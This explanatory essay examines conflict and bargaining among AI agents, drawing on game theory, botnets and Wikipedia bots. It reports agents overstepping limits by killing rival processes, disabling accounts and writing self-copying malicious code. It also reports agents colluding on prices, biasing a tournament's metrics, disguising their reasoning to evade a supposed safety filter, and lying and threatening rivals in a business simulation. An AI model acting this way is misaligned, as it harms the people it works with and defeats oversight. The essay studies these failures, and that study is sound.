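Malware is not intelligent, and the real rivals are the people who run it. XLab, a Chinese security company, cited unnamed sources who said that three people ran Aisuru, with one developing it, one finding weaknesses in devices and one handling sales. KrebsOnSecurity reported that an overhaul in October 2025 turned Aisuru towards a quieter and more profitable business, renting out infected devices to customers who wanted to disguise where their traffic came from. Akamai, an Internet company that helped with the 2026 operation, says that criminals used the four botnets for hundreds of thousands of attacks and sometimes demanded payment from the victims. Rapper Bot lost its devices after the police found the man who allegedly ran it, not because a better program outcompeted it.

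The objection has less force against Tierra and the random soups. Nobody wrote the parasites, and nobody stood to gain if they beat their hosts. People built the environments, and their choices affected what could live there, as the failure of SUBLEQ shows, but they did not direct the contest. These experiments show that programs can exploit and displace each other without an owner who wants them to.

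Still, the creatures in Tierra were not in conflict in the sense of accepting a loss to harm a rival. They had no goals, and a parasite that ran its neighbour's code was only following its own instructions. Digital Red Queen comes closer to a contest between intelligent rivals, because a language model wrote the warriors. But the model wrote them because it was instructed to, and it had no stake in whether they survived.

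The equations do not depend on intelligence or goals. They would apply to AI agents if the agents' success at getting machines determined how many copies of them ran. At present, people usually decide how many copies to run. A company runs more copies of a model when customers pay for them, so the competition for machines is mainly between companies, just as the competition between botnets is between criminals. An agent that could rent or seize machines and start its own copies would be much more like the creatures in Tierra.

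Intelligent agents would make the outcome harder to predict, because they could change the coefficients themselves. An agent could lower them by moving its work to machines its rival did not need, or raise them by learning to delete its rival. Intelligent agents could also bargain over how to divide the machines, which no worm, warrior or Tierran creature can do.

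## Why scarcity leads to fighting in some cases and bargaining in others

An intelligent agent, unlike a worm, could choose between bargaining for machines and fighting over them. Its choice would depend on how much it valued the machines, how much it would lose by fighting, and whether it could rely on the other side to keep a deal.

### Why a chess robot might rob a bank

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would try to acquire resources. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that is present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

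Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors. The robot therefore has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, although neither is part of its goal. It also has a reason to hurry, because it can use resources for longer if it gets them sooner, and others cannot use what it already holds. If somebody else has the resources, it has a reason to get them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". The argument does not establish whether an agent would choose trade or one of the other methods.

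The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent may not pursue a resource even if it would be useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Omohundro's robot robs banks because it cares only about chess. Thorstad thinks developers are unlikely to end up with agents like that, since language models already understand a good deal of human morality. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused when he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

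A model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how an agent will act when stuck on a real task. Agents that were only trying to pass a test attacked Hugging Face, which fits Omohundro's claim that agents go after useful things unless something stops them. The attack does not refute Thorstad, who mainly argues against the much stronger claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity.

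Another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, tested the idea mathematically in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He imagined an agent with randomly generated goals moving through a tree of choices and chance events, and asked whether it would usually prefer the branches that gave it more power. He concluded that the idea contains some truth but may not predict much, because it is often impossible to tell which option gives more power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, an agent might have to choose between a thousand extra processors and a fast link to a network of sensors. The processors would be better for proving theorems, and the sensors for forecasting the weather. The prediction that agents will seek power is more reliable for an agent with a good chance of controlling nearly everything, since almost any goal is easier to achieve from that position.

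### Hawks, doves and owners

In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price tried to explain why animals that compete for food, mates or territory so often stop short of serious injury. They used game theory, and the simplest version of their argument is now known as the Hawk–Dove game. Two animals meet over a prize. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A dove makes threats but retreats if the other animal attacks. Suppose the prize is worth 40 and an injury costs 100. The average results for each strategy are:

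| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −30 | 40 |
| Dove | 0 | 20 |

When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 40 or losing 100, which averages −30. When two doves meet, each gets the prize half the time.

In a population of doves, a hawk does very well, so hawks become more common. In a population of hawks, a dove gets nothing, but that is better than −30, so doves become more common. The numbers stop changing when both strategies do equally well. If h is the fraction of hawks, this happens when

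−30h + 40(1 − h) = 20(1 − h)

which gives h = 0.4. The general rule is that the fraction of hawks equals the prize divided by the cost of injury, or one if the prize is worth more than an injury costs.

At this equilibrium two hawks meet in only 16 per cent of encounters (0.4 × 0.4), so the other 84 per cent end without injury. The average result is 12, compared with 20 if everyone were a dove, but no individual can do better by switching. If the loss from an injury were 400 instead of 100, the fraction of hawks would fall to 10 per cent and only 1 per cent of encounters would end in injury, even though the prize would be just as scarce.

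Competitors can do better still if they follow a rule of ownership, under which whoever arrives first fights to keep the prize and whoever arrives second retreats. If everyone follows the rule, nobody gets hurt and each competitor averages 20. A hawk in this population would gain 40 when it arrived first and average −30 when it arrived second. Each would happen half the time, so its overall average would be 5. A dove would average 10. Neither could spread, so the rule is stable even though arriving first has nothing to do with strength or need.

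The agents on the swarm's message board had a similar custom of letting one agent own a file and asking the others to leave it alone. But a rule of ownership works only if both sides agree on who was first. When a link fails and the two halves of a network assign the same computer to different jobs, each half's records show that half as the owner.

### How the cost of fighting leaves room for a deal

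Unlike hawks and doves, states can negotiate. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they still go to war. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some agreement that both would prefer to fighting.

Suppose agents A and B both want a cluster of computers worth 100. If they fight, A has a 0.6 chance of winning it all, and the fight costs each side 10. Fighting is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers any share above 50 to a fight, and B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 30, which means that A's share must be below 70. Any share for A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both. This is the bargaining range. If p is A's chance of winning, V is the value of the resource, and the costs of fighting are c_A and c_B, the range runs from

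pV − c_A to pV + c_B

The range is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting, which are 20 here. Unequal strength does not narrow it. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.9, the range would move to between 80 and 100. B would get a worse deal but would still be better off accepting it than fighting.

Fearon gave three main reasons why rational opponents might fight anyway, one of which is private information. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide, and fighting would cost each of them 10. If A thinks its chance of winning is 0.8 and B thinks its own is 0.6, A will not accept less than 70 and B will not accept less than 50, so no division satisfies both. Their true chances add up to 1, so their estimates are too high by a combined 0.4, which is worth 40. In general, no bargain is possible when the two sides' combined overconfidence is worth more than the combined cost of fighting,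 which is 20 in this example.

Comparing what they know would help the rivals reach a bargain, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so neither can simply believe the other. Proving an advantage can also destroy it. If A's advantage is a flaw in B's software that B hasn't found, A may have to describe the flaw to prove it exists, and B would then fix it.

Another reason is that one side may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.6 today but will be 0.9 next week, after it has copied itself onto more machines, and no one can use the cluster until then. B can get 30 by fighting today, so A offers it a share of 40. But next week a fight will be worth nothing to B (10 − 10 = 0), so A could take back the whole share and B would have no reason to resist. If B foresees this, it will attack today. Both then do worse than if A had made a promise it could not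 break, since A gets 50 instead of 60 and B gets 30 instead of 40. A might prevent the fight by giving B something now that A could not take back later.

The third reason is that some things are hard to divide. A cluster can have only one leader, and an administrator's password is useless if split. But two agents can often take turns or draw lots, or one can pay the other to give way. Fearon thought this was the least convincing of the three reasons.

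Jesse Clifton's research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), applies this theory to advanced AI systems. It describes how two opponents could use a simulator they both trust to settle a dispute over something indivisible. If A wins 60 per cent of simulated fights, they can give the resource to the winner of a single simulation. On average A gets 60 and B gets 40, and each avoids the 10 it would lose by fighting. The simulator also removes any disagreement about their chances. But the loser still has to hand over the resource, so they would need a way to make the result binding.

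### Programs that read each other's code

A program can open its code to inspection to show that it will keep a promise, which a person cannot do with their mind. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how this could let programs cooperate without a court to enforce their promises, and called the result a program equilibrium.

Suppose two agents share a network link, and each can either limit its traffic or flood the link. If both limit their traffic, each gets 3. If both flood, each gets 1. If only one floods, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Flooding is better for each agent whatever the other does, so both flood and each gets 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

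Now suppose each agent's owner submits a program that can read the other program before it acts. One owner submits this:

*If the other program is identical to this one, limit traffic. Otherwise, flood.*

If both owners submit this program, each gets 3. If one owner submits anything else, the other's program will flood, and the owner who switched can get at most 1. So neither owner gains by switching.

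This program is fragile, because a single extra space in one copy would make both sides flood. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed a sturdier version in 2019. It immediately limits its traffic with a small probability e. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and does the same. When two of these programs interact, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but at every level there is a chance e that the chain will stop. If e is 1 per cent, the chain has 100 levels on average. It always ends with a program that limits its traffic, and every level above copies that choice. The two programs can therefore cooperate even if different people wrote them differently.

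Today's AI agents are much harder to inspect. Nobody can tell by reading an agent's weights whether it will keep a promise. Each side would also have to check that the code it had seen was the code running, and that this code controlled what the agent did. An agent could reveal one program and keep another on a machine its rival didn't know about.

Better ways of making promises would also be better ways of making threats. In the game of Chicken, which has the same structure as Hawk–Dove, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash. Similarly, two agents might each lock in a demand for 60 of the 100 before seeing that the other had done the same. Clifton calls for research into these commitment races and asks when transparency would make them better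 or worse. Transparency might help the agents notice each other's commitments in time, but it also makes committing more attractive, because a commitment is of little use as a threat if the other agent cannot see it.

Researchers are also exploring surrogate goals as a way to make failed bargaining less harmful. An agent that values its database, for example, could adopt the extra goal of protecting a worthless file, and respond to threats against the file exactly as it would have to threats against the database. A rival attempting extortion could then do just as well by threatening the file. If bargaining failed and the rival carried out its threat, nothing of real value would be lost. It is difficult to make the agent care enough about the file for the threat to work without making it give in more often or attract more threats.

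### Copies, speed and hidden goals

Software can also shrink the bargaining range, even when both sides agree about their chances. In each case below, the computers are worth 100, and A would have a 0.6 chance of winning if neither side had the advantage of surprise.

| | A's minimum | B's minimum | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fight costs each side 10 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| A fight costs each side 1 | 59 | 39 | 2 |
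| A fight costs each side 10, and attacking first adds 0.15 to either side's chance | 65 | 45 | Nothing (the demands exceed 100 by 10) |

Copying could produce the second case. Unlike a dead soldier, a lost instance can be replaced from a saved file. Agents would therefore lose less by fighting, and a combined overconfidence of just over two percentage points would be enough to prevent a deal. Copying can also change the balance of power very quickly, which makes it harder for an agent to trust a promise from a rival that is about to grow.

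Speed could produce the third case. If the faster attacker usually won, as in a fencing race between two machines, each rival agent would have a reason to attack first, even if both preferred a deal. If an attack took only a fraction of a second, the agents would also have no time to negotiate once it had begun.

Hidden goals make private information a bigger problem. To know what B will accept, A has to know how strong B is and how much B values the resource. B's owner could change how much B values it by retraining B, without A noticing. An agent could also pretend to want very little until it was strong enough to take everything.

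Some features of software could encourage either fighting or bargaining. Omohundro (2009), in *Creating a Cooperative Future*, suggested that intelligent entities in conflict would make themselves as complicated as possible, so that rivals had to waste resources working out what they were doing. He called this "Mutually Assured Distraction" and argued that the waste would give all sides a reason to make peace. He also thought that weaker entities might be able to survive alongside stronger ones, because setting certain problems seems to be easier than solving them. In Fearon's terms, a conflict that wastes every side's resources widens the bargaining range. But entities that hide how they work also know less about each other's strength, which can close that range. Omohundro did not establish which effect would be larger.

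People usually deal with broken promises by relying on an outside authority, such as a court. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents that different users send across the open Internet would have no shared rules and no common way to settle disputes. A platform's operator could cap how much each agent takes or give some requests priority. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) proposes that agents negotiate over the use of copyrighted works on behalf of creators and users, with legal rules, technical protocols and human institutions supervising the agents.

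A deal between agents can still be bad for everyone else. For example, two agents could avoid a fight over a data centre by agreeing to shut out its other users. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) classes this kind of failure as collusion, in which AI systems cooperate when they should not, and includes a case study of pricing algorithms in the German petrol market. Its other two categories are conflict and miscoordination, in which agents get in each other's way although their goals are compatible.

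### Seven small models and a shared channel

The theory predicts when rational agents will fight, but language models may not behave as it assumes. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, the physicist Neil Johnson (2026) tested how seven agents running small language models would share a scarce resource. His motivating example was devices such as the monitors and pumps on a hospital ward, which might have to share one wireless channel without a central controller. In each round, every agent either tried to use the resource or held back. The resource had a capacity C between 1 and 6, and was overloaded if more than C agents tried to use it.

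The language models had a small part in the decision. Each received a list of how many agents had tried in recent rounds, such as "3,1,2,4,", and estimated the probability of each possible next number. Separate code added up the probabilities of the numbers from 0 to C. This gave f, the model's forecast of the chance that there would be no overload. Each agent also had a disposition, d, between 0 and 1, and it tried to use the resource with probability

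d × f + (1 − d) × (1 − f)

An agent with a d of 1 followed its model's forecast, so if f was 0.7, it tried with a probability of 0.7. An agent with a d of 0 went against the forecast, so it tried with a probability of 0.3. Agents scored a point if they tried and there was room, or held back and there was an overload. Otherwise they lost a point.

Johnson compared five kinds of population. In the simplest, each agent tried at random with probability C ÷ 7. In the second, the agents had identical models and adjusted their dispositions as they went. The third had different models with fixed dispositions, and the fourth had different models with adjustable ones. The fifth was like the fourth, except that the agents also formed tribes. He calculated the results for the first two and ran the other three for 500 rounds at each capacity, with 20 random starting points.

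When the capacity was below 4, the coin-tossers caused the fewest overloads and the identical models that adjusted caused the most. At capacities of 4 or more, the fourth and fifth populations did best, with almost no overloads at high capacities. The order reversed when capacity was about half the population, and did so again in tests with 11 and 15 agents.

Much of the difference comes from the size of the groups relative to the capacity. Three agents that always act together will overload a capacity of 2 but not a capacity of 4. The seven agents usually split into tribes of three, three and one, which kept them from all moving together. In the tests with 15 agents, tribes reduced overloads by about 12 percentage points when the capacity was 6 but increased them by about 9 points when it was 10.

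The agents in Johnson's experiment could only try or hold back. Unlike the agents in the 2026 turf war, they could not damage or block one another, so they could not be hostile like the stranded schoolboys who split into tribes in William Golding's novel *Lord of the Flies*, to which Johnson compares his results. The tribes in the experiment formed through a mechanism Johnson added, which gave agents loyalty to their tribe and moved them to another when that loyalty fell too low. He says it is an open question whether real agents would form such groups on their own.

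He also reports that at a capacity of 1, the resource was overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds, yet in the population with tribes, the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2 per cent of the time. Because only one agent could use the resource without overloading it, and overloads were so frequent, these agents must have earned nearly all of their points by holding back while others overloaded the resource, and hardly ever got the resource themselves.

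Seven agents tossing coins would overload a capacity of 1 in about 26 per cent of rounds, by the binomial formula. That is far better than 91.5 per cent, but the coins' odds depend on both the capacity and the number of agents. A designer who knew both could prevent all overloads by having the agents take turns.

### Larger models and agents that can talk

In a related experiment, larger models did worse than smaller ones. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, put commercial models in groups of three or four and let each agent choose whether to request a unit of a resource. With four agents and a capacity of two, large models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and small ones in 53.8 per cent. Agents that tossed a fair coin would have overloaded it in 31.25 per cent.

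Mori and Johnson warn that the comparison was not fully controlled, because the groups also differed in other ways, such as the personalities their instructions gave them. In groups of three large models with a capacity of one, cautious agents caused overloads in 25 per cent of rounds and optimistic agents in 89 per cent. This 64-point gap is more than three times the gap between large and small models. All the models date from before 2026, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

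The overloads probably happened partly because the agents reasoned alike. If they all see two rounds of low demand, they may all expect demand to stay low and make a request. Similarity probably helped the Hugging Face swarm cooperate, but here it is a disadvantage, as it was in Riedl's guessing game.

The tribes implied by the paper's title are categories that a clustering algorithm found among 154 agents from 43 separate runs. Agents in the same category had similar habits but had often never played together. Some of these habits hurt the agents themselves. For the most cautious type, the longest spell without the resource averaged 73.5 rounds, and three agents requested it every round and never got it. By Hammond and colleagues' definitions, this is mostly miscoordination rather than conflict.

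The agents in these experiments also could not talk to each other, so they had no way to make a deal. Mori and Johnson describe an earlier study by Takata and colleagues in which 20 agents could communicate. They formed social groups, and demand settled slightly above capacity. That suggests communication can help without fully solving the problem, although the two experiments differed in too many ways to compare directly.

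A 2024 experiment called GovSim, by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, gave agents a shared resource they could destroy by taking too much. In one version, five agents fished in a lake that held up to 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever they left each month doubled, up to that limit, so together they could take 50 tonnes a month forever. They could discuss their catches, but even the best model kept its shared resource going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents did better when their instructions told them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, and worse when they could not talk.

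Unfairness might be another obstacle to a lasting deal. Lee and colleagues cite research in which language models dividing up resources often favoured efficiency over equality. An agent that regularly got less than it could win by fighting would have a reason to reject even an efficient division. Lee and colleagues also argue that no existing system combines independent goals, shared rules, real autonomy and a large population. Experiments with three, seven or twenty agents therefore do not show how millions of agents would divide a scarce resource.

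## What AI agents do when their goals clash

Unlike the agents in Johnson's experiments, the programs that edit Wikipedia can interfere with each other's work, because any editor can undo the previous edit. Researchers have disagreed about whether these programs were fighting. The same question comes up with AI agents, which can fight on purpose.

### Wikipedia's bots

A Wikipedia bot is a program that makes routine edits from its own account, such as correcting spelling or removing vandalism. A revert restores an earlier version of a page. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) counted reverts in 13 language editions over roughly Wikipedia's first ten years. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other people 3 times. Bots averaged 185 reverts of other bots on the Portuguese edition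 and 24 on the German edition.

These averages are high partly because bots make so many edits. On the English edition, about 0.2 per cent of bots' edits reverted another bot, whereas about 8 per cent of people's edits reverted another person. But among pairs of English bots with at least one revert between them, 46 per cent had reverted each other, compared with 9 per cent of such human pairs. Reverts between two bots typically came about a month apart, and some exchanges went on for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even bots designed to help can end up in continuous disagreement, probably because their owners have no formal way to coordinate.

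Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, replied that most such reverts were routine maintenance. They collected 561,936 reverts between bots in the articles of seven Wikipedia editions from 2001 to 2016. In 93.9 per cent of cases, the bot that was reverted never reverted the other back on that page. Another 4.5 per cent came from exchanges in which each bot reverted the other once, and about 1.5 per cent from longer exchanges. Half of the reverts undid an edit that was at least 62 days old.

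One of their examples involves a redirect, a page that sends readers from one title to another. In February 2009 somebody added spaces around the dash in the title of an article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot named Xqbot updated an old redirect to match. Later that year somebody else removed the spaces, and another bot, DarknessBot, updated the redirect again. The second update counts as a revert because it restored the text that Xqbot had replaced. But both bots were running the same code for the same purpose, and only the people had disagreed. Work on redirects and on links between language editions accounted for 95.8 per cent of the reverts.

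Both sets of numbers can be right, because they measure different things. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across a whole Wikipedia edition. If Xqbot undoes DarknessBot's edit on one page and DarknessBot undoes Xqbot's edit on another, the two bots have reverted each other, even though neither was responding to the other's edit. Geiger and Halfaker counted only responses on the same page.

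Some Wikipedia bots have genuinely clashed. From April 2010 to October 2012, Mathbot wrote links in a long form in its lists of mathematical topics, and FrescoBot kept shortening them. The bots went back and forth 41 times before somebody reported the problem and a developer fixed it. In July 2016, a fault made CyberBot II delete parts of references that it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT restored them, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages, although their developers agreed about what the references should contain.

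Geiger and Halfaker estimated that about 0.5 per cent of the reverts, and at most 4 per cent, were real conflicts between bots. They sorted the reverts mainly by the summaries that bots attach to their edits. These summaries can be wrong (CyberBot II described its deletions as rescues), but Geiger and Halfaker also checked random samples. Even if the true proportion were several times their estimate, most reverts would still be maintenance. Tsvetkova and colleagues had noted that most of the disagreement involved links between language editions, and had probably ended in 2013 when a central database took over those links.

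Two programs are therefore not necessarily fighting when one undoes the other's work. It also matters whether the second program responds, how soon, and whether both could have done what their developers wanted. Mathbot and FrescoBot could not both succeed, but neither could recognise that it had an opponent, and neither tried to stop the other from editing. AI agents can recognise an opponent and try to stop it.

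### Three agents rewriting one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how agents of this kind behaved in an experiment when they received incompatible instructions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, designed the experiment after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

Each episode began with three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine held an application's server software, which was written in Python. Each instance had to rewrite this software in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and at first did not know about the other two. The application needed only one version, so at most one instance could finish the job as instructed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

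Instances of every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. At first they were wrong, because the others were only following their own instructions. This resembles the mistake of treating every revert as an attack, but these agents could act on their mistake. They shut down each other's programs, wrote scripts to keep doing so, and disabled each other's accounts. They also disguised their own programs, sometimes as another agent's, and some of the malicious code copied itself. These actions gave each agent good evidence that the others were hostile.

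Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended.

| Outcome | What it means |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one of the agents gave up |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to end the dispute |
| Not settled | The dispute was still going on when the episode ended |

Ninety-eight per cent of episodes with Mythos 5, which Anthropic described in June 2026 as its most capable model, ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 usually settled the conflict within two hours.

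In many of the truces, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They apologised in shared files or in notes attached to their code, removed their malicious programs, and asked for a human to intervene. One instance of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had behaved badly.

The 98 per cent figure is based only on how the episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and joined a truce. One instance of Mythos Preview, considering whether to revoke the others' access, recognised that this might harm real colleagues but weighed that against an endless fight that would leave the application unusable. If episodes had been classified by what first stopped the fighting, some of these truces would have counted as force.

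The lockouts may also have helped produce some of the truces. An agent that gives back control it has won shows that it is willing to stop, which gives its rivals more reason to believe it than a promise would. Testing this would require episodes in which no agent could lock the others out.

Anthropic suspects that reaching a truce depends partly on whether a model considers how the others will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do so and kept escalating. More capable models can also use force sooner, so Anthropic does not conclude that they are always more cooperative. The models also differ in training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of capability.

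### Settling the dispute by tournament

In several episodes, instances of Mythos 5 agreed to hold a tournament, measuring how well the application performed in each language and keeping the best version. The instance working in Rust reasoned that an objective test was a constructive way to end the dispute and that Rust would probably win. It looked for measurements that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". In the example Anthropic describes, the Go and TypeScript agents lost and handed over the software.

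This tournament resembles the simulated contest in Clifton's research agenda, which lets two sides settle a dispute over something they cannot divide. It also produced useful information by comparing the competing programs' performance. But nothing forced the losers to accept the result, and all three instances came from the same model. A loser with different training might have questioned the measurements or gone back to sabotage.

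The people who had given the instructions also had no say in the tournament, and whoever wanted the software in Go did not get it. A truce in which the agents stop and ask a human leaves that decision with people. Anthropic sees a tension here, because users want agents to settle problems unsupervised but also to stop and defer when an instruction turns out to be ambiguous.

### A queue, a market and matching choices

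Agents can get in each other's way even when nobody tells them to produce incompatible results. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that checked the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. An agent that asks more often than the others may get ahead, but when they all do it, the extra requests mostly clog the system. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, although it expects the result to depend on the agents' instructions and the model.

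Anthropic also tested for collusion by placing three to eight agents in a pricing game, where each paid the same wholesale price of 10 and was told to maximise its own profit. In the standard theory of such games, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Matching prices alone would not prove collusion, since sellers in a price war also end up charging the same. A price that stayed well above 10 would be stronger evidence.

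The agents could match each other so easily partly because they were alike. When Anthropic started 30 instances of one model at once on a software project, 18 of them gave a branch, a separate line of work on the code, the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Another group was free to build anything impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program.

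Similar choices do not guarantee cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards. Tennenholtz's programs cooperate with identical copies because their code contains an instruction to do so. Without such an instruction, similar agents may both make the worse choice. Anthropic expects agents in the wider world to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models.

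Agents with compatible goals can avoid clashes by working separately. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours. In the largest groups, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared program, but few were accepted, because they often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of theirs accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while also working extensively on shared files. Making one agent the chief executive made little difference. Keeping to separate files could not have resolved the turf war, because those agents had to replace the same software.

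A group can also be productive when its members do not depend on each other. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text, and roughly half the flaws it found were outside the code that the independent agents had to search. After allowing for both differences, Anthropic found the two methods about equally efficient.

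### Whether the agents can trust one another

A truce does little good if one side is lying about it. Anthropic tested how well models detect lies by giving an agent reports from four scripted sources, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict the others, but nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

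Distrust can also lead groups of agents to make wrong decisions. In another test, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts favouring the right one were split among them. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 per cent of episodes, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups using other models. A single agent given all the facts was almost always right. Groups failed because an agent did not insist on the facts only it knew or because the others stuck to the apparent consensus.

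An agent therefore has to be sceptical enough to catch a liar but open enough to believe a lone dissenter who is right. Courts, reputations and markets help people do this, and Anthropic notes that agents do not yet have equivalents. The turf war did not test this trust very hard, because all three agents came from the same model and none had instructions to deceive the others about a truce. A rival that offered a truce to gain time would test it harder.

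### An unplanned fight over shared limits

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with extra safeguards, reports an unplanned conflict between AI agents. Automated monitoring of the company's internal use found one case of agents in a shared workspace ending one another's processes.

The agents were instances of Mythos 5 working on maths problems. A fault in the set-up sometimes started several of them in the same folder, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests to an outside service. Many of them ended the other agents' processes and tried to protect their own. Some gave new processes misleading names or started decoys, and some wrote scripts to remove duplicates.

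Some of the agents also mistook their opponent for a safety filter. They thought the filter was reading their reasoning and ending their processes when it found certain words, so they began to disguise their vocabulary to defend themselves.

Unlike the three programming languages, the maths problems did not clash, because one agent's correct answer did not make another's wrong. With separate folders and separate limits, the agents would have had little to fight over. The film and the forecast sharing one processor were in much the same position, but here the agents attacked each other. Even an ordinary task gives an agent a reason to defend itself, because it cannot finish the task if its process ends.

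Anthropic calls such events very rare, and puts related kinds of misbehaviour at less than one in ten thousand of the model's monitored responses. But most of those responses probably come from an agent with no competitor nearby, so the rate does not measure how often agents fight when they share a limit. The proportion of crowded workspaces in which fighting broke out would be more useful, but it cannot be estimated from a single case.

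### Six agents in a live setting

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) watched six agents in a less controlled setting. They gave the agents email accounts, permanent storage and access to a chat service. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and often tried to make them misbehave. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner with authority over it, but other people could contact it too.

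Among other problems, unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and agents passed on libellous claims. These agents seem to have too readily accepted what others told them, unlike those in the turf war, which were too quick to see an enemy.

The live setting also gave the agents less reason to fight. Each had its own machine and storage, so they were not competing for memory or files. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used their scheduling features. Even when told to act independently, they tended to ask for more guidance.

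When its owner's goals clash with a stranger's, an agent that tries to serve both can damage the owner's property, even if no rival agent is involved. In one case, a researcher asked an agent named Ash, which belonged to somebody else, to keep a fictional password secret, and later to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After she twice approved a more drastic step, it reset its email account and lost access to its own mail, without properly checking that the secret was gone.

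Shapira and colleagues looked for individual examples of weaknesses and didn't measure how often they occur, so their results can show that bad habits spread between agents, but not whether agents with different owners are more likely to cooperate or fight.

### Where the rivalry came from

In Anthropic's turf war experiment, people chose the three languages and gave the agents clashing instructions. The experiment therefore shows that agents running on the same model can be rivals, but not that they develop rival goals by themselves. Most of the Hugging Face swarm also ran on one model, but its members' tasks did not clash and they mostly cooperated. The models and settings differed between the two cases, but the contrast suggests that the agents' tasks mattered more than sharing a model.

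Most of the evidence suggests that agents don't develop goals nobody assigned. Anthropic used other models to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos 5's training and found no sign of unexpected coherent goals. This review could have missed goals that appear only in unusual situations or that the summaries left out. Still, the agents in the turf war and the maths case were all trying to do what people had asked.

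However, the agents chose to sabotage each other without being asked, and in the maths case they did so even though their instructions did not clash. Ordinary tasks and a shared limit can therefore be enough to start a fight that no owner wants, especially if each agent puts its own task first and has the power to stop the others.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that training AI agents to compete may teach them to exploit one another. It cites Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business contest in which Claude lied, threatened rivals, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training for business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

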